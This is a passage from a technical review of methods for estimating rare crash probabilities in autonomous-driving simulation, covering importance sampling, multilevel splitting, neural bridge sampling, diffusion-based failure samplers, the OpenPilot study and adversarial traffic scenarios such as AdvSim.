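| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

For the camera system, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower, both methods had 50,000 runs and there was no larger baseline:

| Threshold γ | Naive | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 |
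| 0.23 | 206 ± 62 | 130 ± 29 |
| 0.24 | 432 ± 90 | 190 ± 31 |
| 0.25 | 675 ± 113 | 452 ± 135 |

The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive sampling. It helped most at the strictest thresholds. At the loosest threshold in each table, its error was no smaller than naive sampling's.

These figures don't include the runs used to find q. For the lidar system, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, or 500,000 in all, on top of the 100,000 in the table. Naive sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at γ = 0.14, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. For the camera system, the search took 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, and importance sampling still beats naive sampling at the strictest threshold when these runs are counted. The search is worthwhile when the tester can keep it short or reuse the result for the next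 version of the software.

Seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates are also lower than the naive estimate beside them (the larger one, for the lidar system). At γ = 0.19, the gap to the 1.3-million-run baseline is about 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds in each table share the same runs, so the eight comparisons are not independent, and chance may explain the pattern. The same pattern would also appear if q rarely produced some kinds of failure.

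In the final distributions, the other cars started in positions that boxed in the ego vehicle, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. Starting conditions had half the variance of the base distribution and were concentrated on the dangerous arrangements. The other drivers also changed lanes and braked hard more often.

### When the base distribution is wrong

The standard error describes only the randomness of the draws. It leaves out any error in P0, which can be far larger. Small changes to the invented traffic model in the cut-in example show how much this matters:

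| Base distribution | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Original: gap varies by 6 m, independent of closing speed | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 73,000) |
| Gap varies by 7 m | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ (one in 9,300) |
| Correlation of −0.3 between gap and closing speed | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 11,000) |
| Correlation of +0.3 between gap and closing speed | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ (one in 1.2 million) |

Raising the standard deviation of the gap from 6 to 7 m makes crashes about eight times as frequent. A tester who used 6 m when the true value was 7 m could, after about 54,000 runs, report a failure rate that is about eight times too low but has a standard error of only 1%. The correlation between gap and speed difference has an even larger effect. At a correlation of +0.3, drivers tend to leave more room when they are much slower than the car behind, and at −0.3 they tend to leave less. The two failure rates differ by a factor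 of about 100, although the distributions of gaps and of speeds are each unchanged.

About 200 recorded cut-ins would be enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 6 m from one of 7 m, provided that gaps follow a normal curve. Checking the curve at the small gaps where crashes happen takes far more data. Sarkar and Czarnecki used 74,449 cut-ins from a large University of Michigan recording project. If those gaps followed the invented distribution, only about nine would be below 7.9 m, and about one cut-in would end in a crash. The shape of the curve between and below those few gaps is largely an assumption.

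Testers can check this sensitivity without running new simulations, because the outcome of a run does not depend on P0. They can put a different p0 into the weights and recompute the estimate, as long as q still covers the failures that matter under the new model. A range of estimates over several plausible traffic models is more informative to an evaluator than a single estimate with a very small error.

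O'Kelly and colleagues say that their method can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently when P0 is inaccurate. However, the estimate of how often those scenarios occur becomes unreliable.

### Better samplers

Sarkar and Czarnecki sampled from their own driver model instead of a generic family of curves, so engineers get a result that describes a recognisable kind of driver. They searched over the model's eight types of driver for the behaviour that caused the most near-crashes, which they defined as a gap of 1 cm or less while the ego vehicle was moving. Naive sampling produced a near-crash in 0.056% of runs, while their sampler and the cross-entropy method both produced one in 3% to 4%, 60 to 73 times as often. They claim a speed-up of about 10,000 times over naive sampling, but these rates alone do not support that figure.

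Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used a neural network to predict failures before running the simulation. Their system drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and any contact with a wall counted as a failure. A fully trained driver crashed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the predictor on crashes from earlier in the driver's training, when it still made many mistakes. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of tracks and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. They found a first crash after a median of 5 runs, compared with about 1,000 when tracks were chosen at random. Across five trained drivers, the reduction in runs ranged from 65-fold to 250-fold, with a median of 198-fold.

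To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues accept each track with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted crash probability. A track with a predicted risk of 4% has a 20% chance of acceptance, and one with a risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance. They use the square root because the outcome on a given track is partly random, so the best sampler also spreads runs over moderately risky tracks. An inaccurate predictor requires more runs, but the estimate remains correct on average as long as no track has a predicted risk of zero. The approach assumes that the final driver fails in ways related to its earlier mistakes. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the tests will be less likely to include the tracks where it occurs.

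Crashes are also rare in the data used to train a sampler. Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones. The network learns when a surrounding car should attempt a dangerous manoeuvre, and at other times the car follows the ordinary traffic model. This also helps keep the importance weights from becoming extreme. If a car makes 100 decisions in a run and the network alters three, the weight is a product of three ratios instead of 100. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to build test environments, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites it as evidence that learned methods can actively expose failures.

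When each simulation takes a lot of computation and a scenario has few variables, the tester can fit a fast statistical model to the results and compute the failure rate from that model. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a neural network that detects runways in images from a landing aircraft. Each scenario is defined by the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and the network fails if it doesn't detect the runway. In each round, the method picks three new scenarios: one where the statistical model is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one from the predicted failure region. Unlike the cross-entropy method, it needs only a pass or fail result from each run.

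After 999 simulations, 571 of which were failures, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³. Naive sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of runs, for a relative error of about 40%. The final estimate comes from evaluating the fitted model on a 500-by-500 grid. Such a grid is infeasible for a scenario with 24 starting values, let alone one with hundreds of variables. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends largely on the distributions they assumed for approach angle and distance.

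In driving, many of those variables are choices other road users make at successive moments. A fixed distribution for each moment samples poorly because the most dangerous action depends on where everyone is. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a neural network that takes in the current state and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance. The weight of a run is the product, over all time steps, of the disturbance's probability under the base distribution divided by its probability under the network's distribution.

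One of their tests is based on the pedestrian crossing of Koren and colleagues, and the sampler controls five numbers at each of 100 steps. In another, a controller tries to keep a pendulum upright against random pushes, and the pendulum can fall left or right. Each method used 50,000 runs per estimate and repeated the estimate ten times. The true failure rates, from 10 million naive runs, were 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ for the pedestrian crossing and 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the pendulum.

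| Method | Crosswalk: average error | Crosswalk: average size of error | Pendulum: average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | +15% | 28% | −39% |
| Cross-entropy | −22% | 22% | −54% |
| Earlier reinforcement-learning sampler | −26% | 41% | −41% |
| State-dependent sampler | −2% | 9% | −4% |

At the crosswalk, the new sampler learned to slow the pedestrian slightly, which kept them in front of the car for longer. Its pendulum result is as accurate as the test can measure, because the 10 million naive runs it was compared with contained only about 200 failures, which gives them an error of about 7%. By 2026, commercial software also used importance sampling, as in the truck tests by Warner and colleagues.

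### Failures that the sampler never visits

For the pendulum, the ten cross-entropy estimates of the failure rate were on average 54% too low. They varied by only about 5 percentage points, so repeating the test would have made the wrong answer look reliable. The sampler had learned to push the pendulum in one direction, and its samples almost never included falls in the other.

The same thing can happen with the cut-in. Suppose the ego vehicle also has a fault that makes it stop tracking any car that cuts in more than 55 m ahead, so that it hits the car if it is travelling faster. These crashes are about as rare as the short-range ones, so the fault doubles the failure probability to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. A sampler centred on a gap of 7.9 m draws a gap above 55 m about once in 500 trillion runs. After 540 runs, the tester would still report a failure probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and an error of 10%.

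The estimator is still correct on average. If the tester did draw one of the missing failures, its weight could be in the tens of billions, which would make up for all the tests that missed it. But the tester calculates the standard error only from the weights of the scenarios drawn, so the missing failures do not affect it.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this happens in a simple case with one failure region on each side of the average. They call the locally most likely failures "dominating points" and show that a sampler made of normal curves is reliable if it has one curve at each such point. In a two-variable test with two dominating points, a cross-entropy sampler with a single normal curve found only one. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, while its reported error was mostly below 5%. The sampler performed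 well with two curves, but a tester has to know or guess how many are needed. Multilevel splitting, which approaches rare failures in stages, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low in the same test.

One way to detect the problem is to compare the estimate with naive sampling at a looser threshold, where failures are common enough to count, as in the highway results at γ = 0.19. This works only if the missed failures also appear at the looser threshold. Another way is to compare estimates from different samplers. A missed region makes an estimate too low, so when two stable estimates disagree, the higher one is usually more credible. Arief and colleagues reasoned this way in a car-following test whose true crash rate they did not know.

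The tester can also take a tenth of the draws from P0. No weight can then exceed 10, so a single draw can't dominate the result. However, the draws from P0 are unlikely to find a very rare fault. In 540 runs, the 54 draws from P0 would have less than a 0.1% chance of including a cut-in that triggers the tracking fault.

Deliberate exploration is more effective when there are few variables. Moss and colleagues tested their three selection rules on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. With 90 runs, choosing only scenarios near the predicted boundary gave an error of 94%, because the search stayed in one region. Choosing only predicted failures gave 22%, and using all three rules gave 3.6%.

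Arief and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard, an upper bound on the failure probability. Their method uses a first batch of runs to train a neural network that separates safe scenarios from failures. It then enlarges the predicted failure region to include every scenario that the safe runs have not ruled out, and applies importance sampling to this larger region. Errors in the network can only raise the estimate. In the two-variable test, the upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true value. In the car-following test, the researchers say that about 1,000 runs, taking 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million. Naive sampling would need 3.7 months.

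The guarantee depends on the assumption that if a scenario fails, every scenario that is more extreme in all its variables fails too. Arief and colleagues call this orthogonal monotonicity. Without it, a safe run could not rule out milder scenarios that nobody has tested. The assumption holds for the original cut-in, so a safe outcome at 11 m and 6.5 m/s means that every larger gap with a lower closing speed is also safe. The tracking fault breaks the assumption because it causes crashes at 55 m in cut-ins that the safe run at 11 m would have ruled out. Arief and colleagues suggest handling such systems by learning a new way to describe the scenarios that makes the assumption hold, but their proof does not cover that step.

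## Reaching rare failures in stages and sampling their different kinds

Multilevel splitting estimates a failure probability by starting from ordinary scenarios and moving them towards failure in stages, keeping the dangerous ones. The tester doesn't have to choose the shape of a sampling distribution in advance. The idea goes back to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on particle transmission. According to Corso and colleagues, multilevel splitting copes better with many variables than methods that fit an explicit distribution, such as the cross-entropy method.

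### Five stages of one in ten

A probability of one in 100,000 is hard to estimate directly, but it is also the product of five probabilities of one in ten. Splitting uses a series of falling levels for the safety measure, from L₀ = ∞ down to L_K = γ, and the identity

p_γ = ∏_k P0(f(X) ≤ L_k | f(X) ≤ L_{k−1}).

Each factor is the share of the scenarios below one level that are also below the next. Norden and colleagues use an adaptive version, which sets the levels during the test:

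1. Draw N scenarios from P0 and run them.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of them, say the most dangerous 10%, lies at or below it. If that level would be stricter than γ, use γ.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share at or below the level.
4. Discard the safer scenarios and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
5. Vary each copy through a series of small random changes, running a new simulation for each change.
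6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches γ.

In the cut-in example, where f is the gap that remains once the speeds match, the levels come out as follows:

| Stage | Level | Share at or below it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 m | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 12.5 m | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 7.5 m | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 3.2 m | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0 m (crash) | 0.14 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Step 5 needs a rule for accepting changes, to keep the copies from drifting away from realistic traffic. A common rule rejects any change that takes the scenario back above the level. It accepts any other change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density under P0 to the old one, or always if the new density is higher. For example, a copy might have a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s when the level is 12.5 m. A change to 11 m and 5.5 m/s stays below the level but has only 45% of the density,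 so the tester accepts it 45% of the time. A change to 18 m and 4 m/s is much more common in traffic, but the tester rejects it because it would leave 14.7 m to spare. Over many changes, the scenarios settle into the proportions in which P0 would produce them below that level.

If the draws in each stage were independent, estimating the failure probability in the cut-in example with a 10% error would take about 4,200 scenarios per stage. With ten changes per copy, the total is about 155,000 simulations, compared with 7.3 million for naive Monte Carlo. Importance sampling needed only 540, but the tester first had to locate the most likely crash. Splitting has the greatest advantage over naive Monte Carlo when failures are very rare. If the failure probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, both the number of stages and the scenarios needed per stage double, so splitting needs four times as many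 simulations, while naive Monte Carlo needs 100,000 times as many.

Copies of the same survivor resemble each other, so the real error is larger than the one calculated here. Norden and colleagues say that the number of scenarios and the quality of the random changes limit the kinds of failure that splitting can find. Splitting also relies on f to indicate that a failure is near. In the earlier example, a fault makes the ego vehicle lose track of any car cutting in more than 55 m ahead. A cut-in at 54 m leaves a huge gap, so the first stage discards it, and no later stage returns to that region. Splitting can find the fault only if one of the 4,200 original draws triggers it, which happens in about 6% of tests. In those tests the copies multiply, and the estimate comes out about nine times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a tester who runs only one will usually report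 half the true rate.

### Restarting a run partway through

Crashes often result from a series of small errors. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, argue that importance sampling works better for failures caused by a single momentary error, and that its learning step can fail to converge when simulations are long. Their version of splitting copies a run only up to the moment it first falls below the current level, then simulates the rest again with new random errors. If the ego vehicle has misjudged a neighbouring vehicle's position for three seconds and drifted towards that vehicle, every copy continues from there.

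Innes and Ramamoorthy test their method on a highway lane change around an obstacle, with safety rules written in signal temporal logic. The random element is the perception system, which they replace with a statistical model of a real detector's errors. Finding when a run crosses a level requires knowing the robustness of every partial run, so the method stores intermediate values and updates them at each time step. They report better estimates with fewer simulations than naive Monte Carlo and importance sampling.

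Restarting a run partway through helps only if the rest of the run is still partly random. In the highway model of O'Kelly and colleagues, the 404 driver weights are fixed at the start, so restarted copies could differ only in the drivers' moment-to-moment choices, and an aggressive driver would stay aggressive in every copy.

### OpenPilot on a simulated highway

In 2019 Norden and colleagues applied splitting to OpenPilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which steers and controls speed on highways under a human driver's supervision. They describe this as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. At the time, more than 4,500 vehicles with OpenPilot had driven over 10 million miles, but nobody had published rigorous safety statistics.

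The software ran on comma.ai's own camera device and had never run in a simulator. The researchers built a version for ordinary computers, which passes simulated images to the vision networks through a fake camera driver and uses the simulator's clock. It also runs the control components in a fixed order to make runs more repeatable.

Each run takes place in the simulator CARLA and lasts at most 10 seconds, on a 1 km stretch of road with one bend. OpenPilot drives one of six vehicles. A scenario consists of 426 numbers: the 404 driver weights of the 2018 highway model, a position, lane offset and speed for each vehicle, and four numbers for the weather. A run counts as a failure if the time to collision falls below 0.1 seconds. Unlike in the 2018 test, this time is calculated from the outlines of both vehicles, but some failures are still extremely close calls without contact.

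The reference was a set of about 160,000 naive runs, of which roughly one in 10,000 failed. At 20 m/s, a 10-second run covers 200 m, so that rate is about one failure per 2,000 km, or 1,250 miles. With only about 16 failures in the reference, the rate has a standard error of about 25%.

Splitting, which started from 450 scenarios, reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten compared with the same number of naive runs. Naive Monte Carlo did better for events more common than one in 1,000. Splitting also produces a set of failures but no way to draw new ones, so the researchers trained a normalising flow on that set. This neural network reshapes a standard normal distribution through a chain of reversible functions. Where a function stretches a region to twice its size, the density there halves, so the tester can calculate the exact density of any scenario and hence its importance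 weight. The flow produced about 1,000 times as many failures as naive sampling. Its estimates had about a hundredth of the variance of the naive estimates, even when the naive method was given as many additional runs as splitting had used.

### Four clusters and one shared fault

To sort the failures, Norden and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of variables along which a set of points varies most. Plotted along the two strongest combinations, the failures formed four clusters:

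| | Small speed differences | Large speed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight on the camera | glancing collisions | hard impacts |
| Rain | glancing collisions | hard impacts |

In one sunlight crash, OpenPilot did not detect the car ahead and ran into it. In one rain crash, it got the lane boundaries wrong. Under the model, the median likelihood of a rain failure was twice that of a sunlight failure.

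This ranking depends heavily on a weather distribution that the researchers made up. In it, rain falls in about 42% of runs, far more often than on most highways, and the sun is equally likely to be at any height from the horizon to directly overhead. A driver who commutes east at sunrise would face low sun much more often. The ranking also compares the probabilities of typical members of each cluster, not the total probabilities of the clusters.

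The most useful finding came from OpenPilot's debug output. In one sunlight crash, the vision system at first located the car ahead with little uncertainty. Once the sun blinded the camera, the system correctly gave the car's position a high uncertainty, and its best estimate of that position moved much further forward. The planner used that estimate without leaving a margin for the uncertainty, treated the road as clear, and accelerated into the car.

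The vision system and the planner could each easily have passed a separate test, because the vision system had reported its uncertainty correctly and the planner had chosen a path that was safe for the position it received. Norden and colleagues recommend improving the vision system's performance in bad weather and making the planner drive more cautiously when the vision system is uncertain.

The rate of one in 1,250 miles applies to the simulation, not to cars on the road. Most cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which CARLA could not simulate at the time and which might have prevented some of the crashes. The simulation also left out the human driver, who could have braked, and the monitoring system that switches OpenPilot off when the driver looks away. In 2018 comma.ai claimed about one disengagement, in which the driver takes over, per hour of driving. At 20 m/s, 1,250 miles take 28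 hours, so by that figure drivers took over far more often than the simulated car failed. Nobody knows how many of the simulated failures drivers would have prevented.

### Smooth steps in place of hard levels

Splitting varies its copies blindly. If failures occupy a thin or curved region, most random changes leave it and the tester rejects them. Neural bridge sampling, from Sinha and colleagues, replaces each hard level with a penalty that grows with the margin of safety:

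ρ_k(x) = p0(x) exp(−β_k max(f(x) − γ, 0)).

Failures keep their full density, while safer scenarios lose more of theirs as β_k rises with each stage. In the cut-in example with β = 0.5 per metre, a cut-in that ends with 4 m to spare keeps 14% of its density, and the average cut-in, with 27.75 m to spare, keeps about one millionth.

Because the penalty is smooth, the tester can use the gradient of f, which gives the change in safety for a small change in each variable. At the average cut-in, shortening the gap by 1 m or raising the closing speed by 1 m/s reduces the margin by about 1 m. The sampler moves a scenario like a ball rolling over a landscape that is low where ρ_k is high. One slope pushes the scenario back towards ordinary traffic, another pushes it towards failure, and β_k sets the balance between them.

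To turn the stages into a probability, the method needs the ratio between the totals Z_k and Z_{k−1} of consecutive densities. It estimates this ratio from the scenarios of both stages:

Z_k / Z_{k−1} ≈ mean_{k−1}[√(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1})] / mean_k[√(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k)].

Here mean_k is the average over the scenarios of stage k. The failure probability is the product of these ratios multiplied by the share of the last stage's scenarios that fail. The estimate is accurate only if neighbouring stages overlap. The method therefore trains a normalising flow at each stage to map the scenarios to a distribution close to a standard normal, which makes neighbouring stages much more alike.

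The driving comparison uses CarRacing, a video game in which a single car follows a randomly generated track. Over 2 million runs each, two neural-network drivers earned almost the same average reward, 903 and 899. A run failed if the reward was 150 or less. By that measure the first driver, AttentionAgentRacer, failed in about 25 runs per million and the second, WorldModelRacer, in about 9.5. The table gives the typical spread of ten repeated estimates, as a share of the true rate:

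| Method | AttentionAgentRacer | WorldModelRacer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 104% | 98% |
| Multilevel splitting | 101% | 90% |
| Bridge sampling without flows | 95% | 89% |
| Neural bridge sampling | 48% | 35% |

Average reward therefore did not reveal a 2.6-fold difference in the rate of serious failures. Only the full method came close to measuring this difference, and even its individual estimates were often off by a third or a half. Gradients helped little without the flows. The game does not supply gradients, so the researchers estimated them from a statistical model fitted to earlier runs, which may have limited their benefit. The game also has no other traffic, so the result is little evidence of how the method would handle drivers who react.

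Splitting did worse than naive Monte Carlo in another of their tests. A small neural network drives a car up a hill, and earlier researchers had formally verified that it succeeds from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the network then failed in 16 runs per million. The failures lay in a thin, irregular region, and the typical error was 74% for splitting, 49% for naive Monte Carlo and 31% for neural bridge sampling.

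### Diffusion models trained on their own near misses

A diffusion model can also represent failure regions with complicated shapes, and it needs no gradients from the simulator. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained one to generate disturbances, such as a sequence of sensor errors, that make a system fail. Their method, DiFS, gives the model a target value for the safety measure, and the model generates a disturbance meant to produce that value.

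There are too few failures at the start to train on, so DiFS lowers its threshold toward failure in stages. It first trains the model on ordinary disturbances and their scores. It then uses the model to generate disturbances with target scores between the current threshold and failure, runs them, and records their actual scores. It lowers the threshold to a level that the most dangerous half of the new runs reached (the most dangerous 30% in one test). DiFS then retrains the model on all runs so far that meet the current threshold, and repeats the loop until the threshold reaches failure.

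DiFS lowers the threshold as splitting does, but it also gives the tester a model that can generate new failures. Unlike the cross-entropy method, it keeps old runs and assumes no simple shape for the failure region. Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems with up to 1,200 variables and report that its failures were more faithful and more varied than those from the cross-entropy method or adaptive stress testing.

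DiFS retrains without importance weights, so the failures it generates aren't guaranteed to occur in the same proportions as under P0. Researchers have to check the proportions afterwards against failures from naive sampling, which takes many runs when failures are rare. For one intersection problem in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues used three weeks of cluster time for about 770 million naive runs.

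In the test, the ego vehicle enters a four-way intersection from the south and another car comes from one of the four roads. Both follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The diffusion model generates errors in the ego vehicle's measurement of the other car's position and velocity at each of 23 steps. Starting positions and speeds vary, and the diffusion model, unlike DiFS, takes them as input.

The researchers compared the samples with the naive failures on two scores. Density measures how much the samples concentrate where true failures are common, and it can exceed 1. Coverage measures how much of the variety of true failures the samples include, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

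| Other car comes from | Failures in naive runs | Failures in samples: diffusion / cross-entropy | Density: diffusion / cross-entropy | Coverage: diffusion / cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 per million | 21% / 0% | 0.90 / none | 0.80 / none |
| East | 92 per million | 1.6% / 1.4% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |
| West | 22 per million | 0.9% / 0.7% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
| North | 757 per million | 0.5% / 1.3% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |

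When the other car comes from the south, the diffusion model produces failures about 150,000 times as often as naive sampling, but from the north only about six times as often, after 90 hours of training. From the west, its samples miss more than half of the variety of failures. The cross-entropy method used a single normal distribution, and a mixture of several would have been a stronger baseline. All the failures depend on sensor errors, so the test excludes crashes that the other driver's behaviour alone would cause.

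### Using the samples while driving

A car could use a fast enough sampler to predict its own likely failures while driving. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) trained a second model to imitate the intersection model in one step instead of 1,000. This cut the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. At each moment, the planner generates 200 sequences of sensor errors, simulates them, and keeps the 40 most dangerous. It then chooses the path that stays furthest from every position the other car takes in those 40 runs.

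In 130,000 simulations per controller, the new planner collided 11 times and the Intelligent Driver Model 29 times. The difference is statistically significant, but the car did not reach its destination within the 23 steps in about 86% of runs with either controller. The sampler learned from the old controller's failures, so the planner avoids those, but the planner's own failures may be different. The faster model is also less varied. For cars from the north, coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20, so the planner accounts for only a small part of what could go wrong there.

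### Tests on a commercial truck

The Intelligent Driver Model is easy to break. In Warner and colleagues' simulated truck cut-in, it crashed in 40% of runs with random position errors, while the same kind of errors caused no collisions with the commercial planner. The study's second method, DiFS, found likelier failures in that planner than adaptive stress testing did. Warner and colleagues say their July 2026 study is the first to use DiFS on a commercial planner. DiFS caused nine collisions in 300 runs, and each cost about 52 cents of computing time, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing.

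Warner and colleagues then grouped 300 failures with PCA and K-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. They converted the averages of three clusters back into typical sequences of sensor errors, which they call "eigenfailures". Replaying these sequences caused a collision in every scenario they tried, so an engineer can replay three runs instead of 300. However, the 300 failures came from adaptive stress testing, so the clusters may be three variants of the one pattern that this solver tends to find. The first three components also explained only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road, so the typical sequences leave out much of what distinguishes individual failures.

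*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on inputs together with the system's responses. If one input in 1,000 leads into a dangerous area and one response in 1,000 there is a failure, both occur in one draw in a million. The method multiplies the model's density by exp(βS), where S is a learned danger score, which raises the probability of both at once. Most sampling takes place in the diffusion model, and the tester uses the real simulator only to train the score.

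The diffusion model does not have to represent the system accurately to help find failures, but the frequencies in an inaccurate model are not a reliable estimate of how often the system fails. The tests included standard benchmark systems and a tractor-trailer manoeuvring task, but no road traffic.

### What a ranked list of failure modes adds

With the tracking fault, the ego vehicle in the cut-in example has two failure modes. It brakes too late for close cut-ins, and it loses track of distant ones. Each occurs in about 14 cut-ins per million. A search for the most likely failure would return a cut-in at 55 m, which is slightly more probable than any crash at short range, so the engineer would learn nothing about the braking problem. The total rate of 28 per million doesn't show that there are two problems. An engineer who has both modes and their rates can see that repairing the tracking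 software would halve the number of crashes and that any further reduction would require better braking.

To rank modes in this way, the tester needs the probability of each mode j:

p_j = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) 1{f(x_i) ≤ γ} 1{x_i belongs to mode j}.

This is the importance-sampling estimate restricted to one group of failures, and the values add up to the total rate. After splitting, the tester can instead multiply the total rate by each mode's share of the final scenarios. Counting the failures from DiFS or adaptive stress testing would not work, because the number of samples in a cluster depends on how the sampler learned. Wang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they tried to train one model for all four roads. Failures with cars from the north were so frequent that they dominated the training data, and the model missed the others.

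The rates also help testers compare designs. Sinha and colleagues tested two simulated rockets in gusty wind. The second missed the landing pad about ten times as often as the first, but its failures were more concentrated, so a single change to the design might remove more of them. If a software update halves the rate of one failure mode and doubles that of another equally common one, the total rises by only a quarter, and a tester who tracks only the total could mistake the increase for noise.

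A cluster is a statistical pattern and may not correspond to a cause. PCA gives the most weight to the variables that vary most, so the result depends on the units the tester chooses and what the scenario records. OpenPilot's failures separated by weather and speed because the scenario included those variables. The planner's failure to account for uncertainty was not among the 426 variables, so no clustering of scenarios could have isolated it. The researchers found it because comma.ai publishes its source code and they could examine what the software computed before a crash.

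## Turning recorded traffic into dangerous traffic with learned models

Recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no crashes, but in many recorded moments, one driver acting differently could have caused one. Some researchers therefore start from a recorded scene, keep the road and the vehicles' starting positions, and change what one or more drivers do over the next few seconds. They limit these changes with a model of real driving, which can be as simple as a bound on how sharply a car can turn or as complex as a neural network trained on thousands of recordings.

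A tester who starts from a recording doesn't have to invent starting positions and speeds the way O'Kelly and colleagues did for their highway test. But an altered scene can be close to a real one and still be very unlikely. Oncoming cars on two-lane roads routinely pass within a metre or two of each other and almost never swerve across the centre line, so moving one car's path 2 m into the other lane turns a common scene into an extremely rare one.

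### Physical limits and matching lidar data

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) alters recorded traffic only in ways that are physically possible. It picks a vehicle that can reach the ego vehicle and varies that vehicle's acceleration and path curvature at each time step, within fixed bounds. It can also slightly shift the vehicle's starting position, heading and speed. A kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front wheel and one rear wheel, turns these values into a path that a real vehicle could drive. The method rejects any path that would hit another road user, or would hit the ego vehicle if it drove as its human driver did in the recording. The ego vehicle therefore has at least one way through the new scene, which is to follow the human's path.

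Once a vehicle moves differently, the recorded sensor data no longer match the scene. AdvSim corrects the lidar data in four steps:

1. It removes the points that came from the vehicle in its old position.
2. It fills the hole with points from a 3D model of the background.
3. It adds simulated points for the vehicle in its new position.
4. It deletes the points that the vehicle now hides from view.

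The driving system under test receives these altered data, so the search can also find perception failures. In one example, changing a bus's path leads the ego vehicle to hit a pedestrian crossing the road. Most other methods in this section assume perfect perception and test only the planner.

Bayesian optimisation chooses which paths to try, guided by a score that rewards collisions and departures from the human driver's path. Against one driving system, it caused collisions in 28.5% of scenes with 75 tries per scene, while a genetic algorithm caused them in 23.3% with 1,600 tries per scene.

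Wang and colleagues applied AdvSim to four neural-network driving systems. They took the 6 seconds with the most potential for conflict from each 25-second city recording and changed one vehicle.

| Driving system | Collisions, original scenes | Collisions, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The collision rates for the original scenes are far too high for a usable car. The test is open loop, meaning the system sees 1 second of lidar data and commits to a plan for the next 5 seconds. A real car would revise its plan several times a second and avoid many of these collisions.

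Scenes that make one system crash are often harmless to another. P3 collided in 32.0% of the scenes that AdvSim had built against it, but in only 14.0% of those built against NMP and 13.1% of those built against PLT. It collided in 6.8% of the scenes built against the imitation-learning system, less than in the original recordings. A fixed library of dangerous scenes can therefore make a new system look safe only because nobody searched for its weaknesses. Scenes built against P3, which had the lowest collision rate to begin with, transferred better, and the other three systems collided in 22% to 26% of them.

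The scenes are also useful as training data. After P3 was trained on them, its collision rate in altered scenes fell from 32.0% to 17.7%. Training only on difficult real recordings reduced the rate to 21.1%, so the generated scenes account for a fairly small part of the gain.

### STRIVE: searching over compressed codes

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduces STRIVE, a method that searches for scenarios inside a learned traffic model. The model is meant to keep the search close to what drivers actually do, since the laws of physics also allow a car to stop dead on an empty highway or turn into oncoming traffic.

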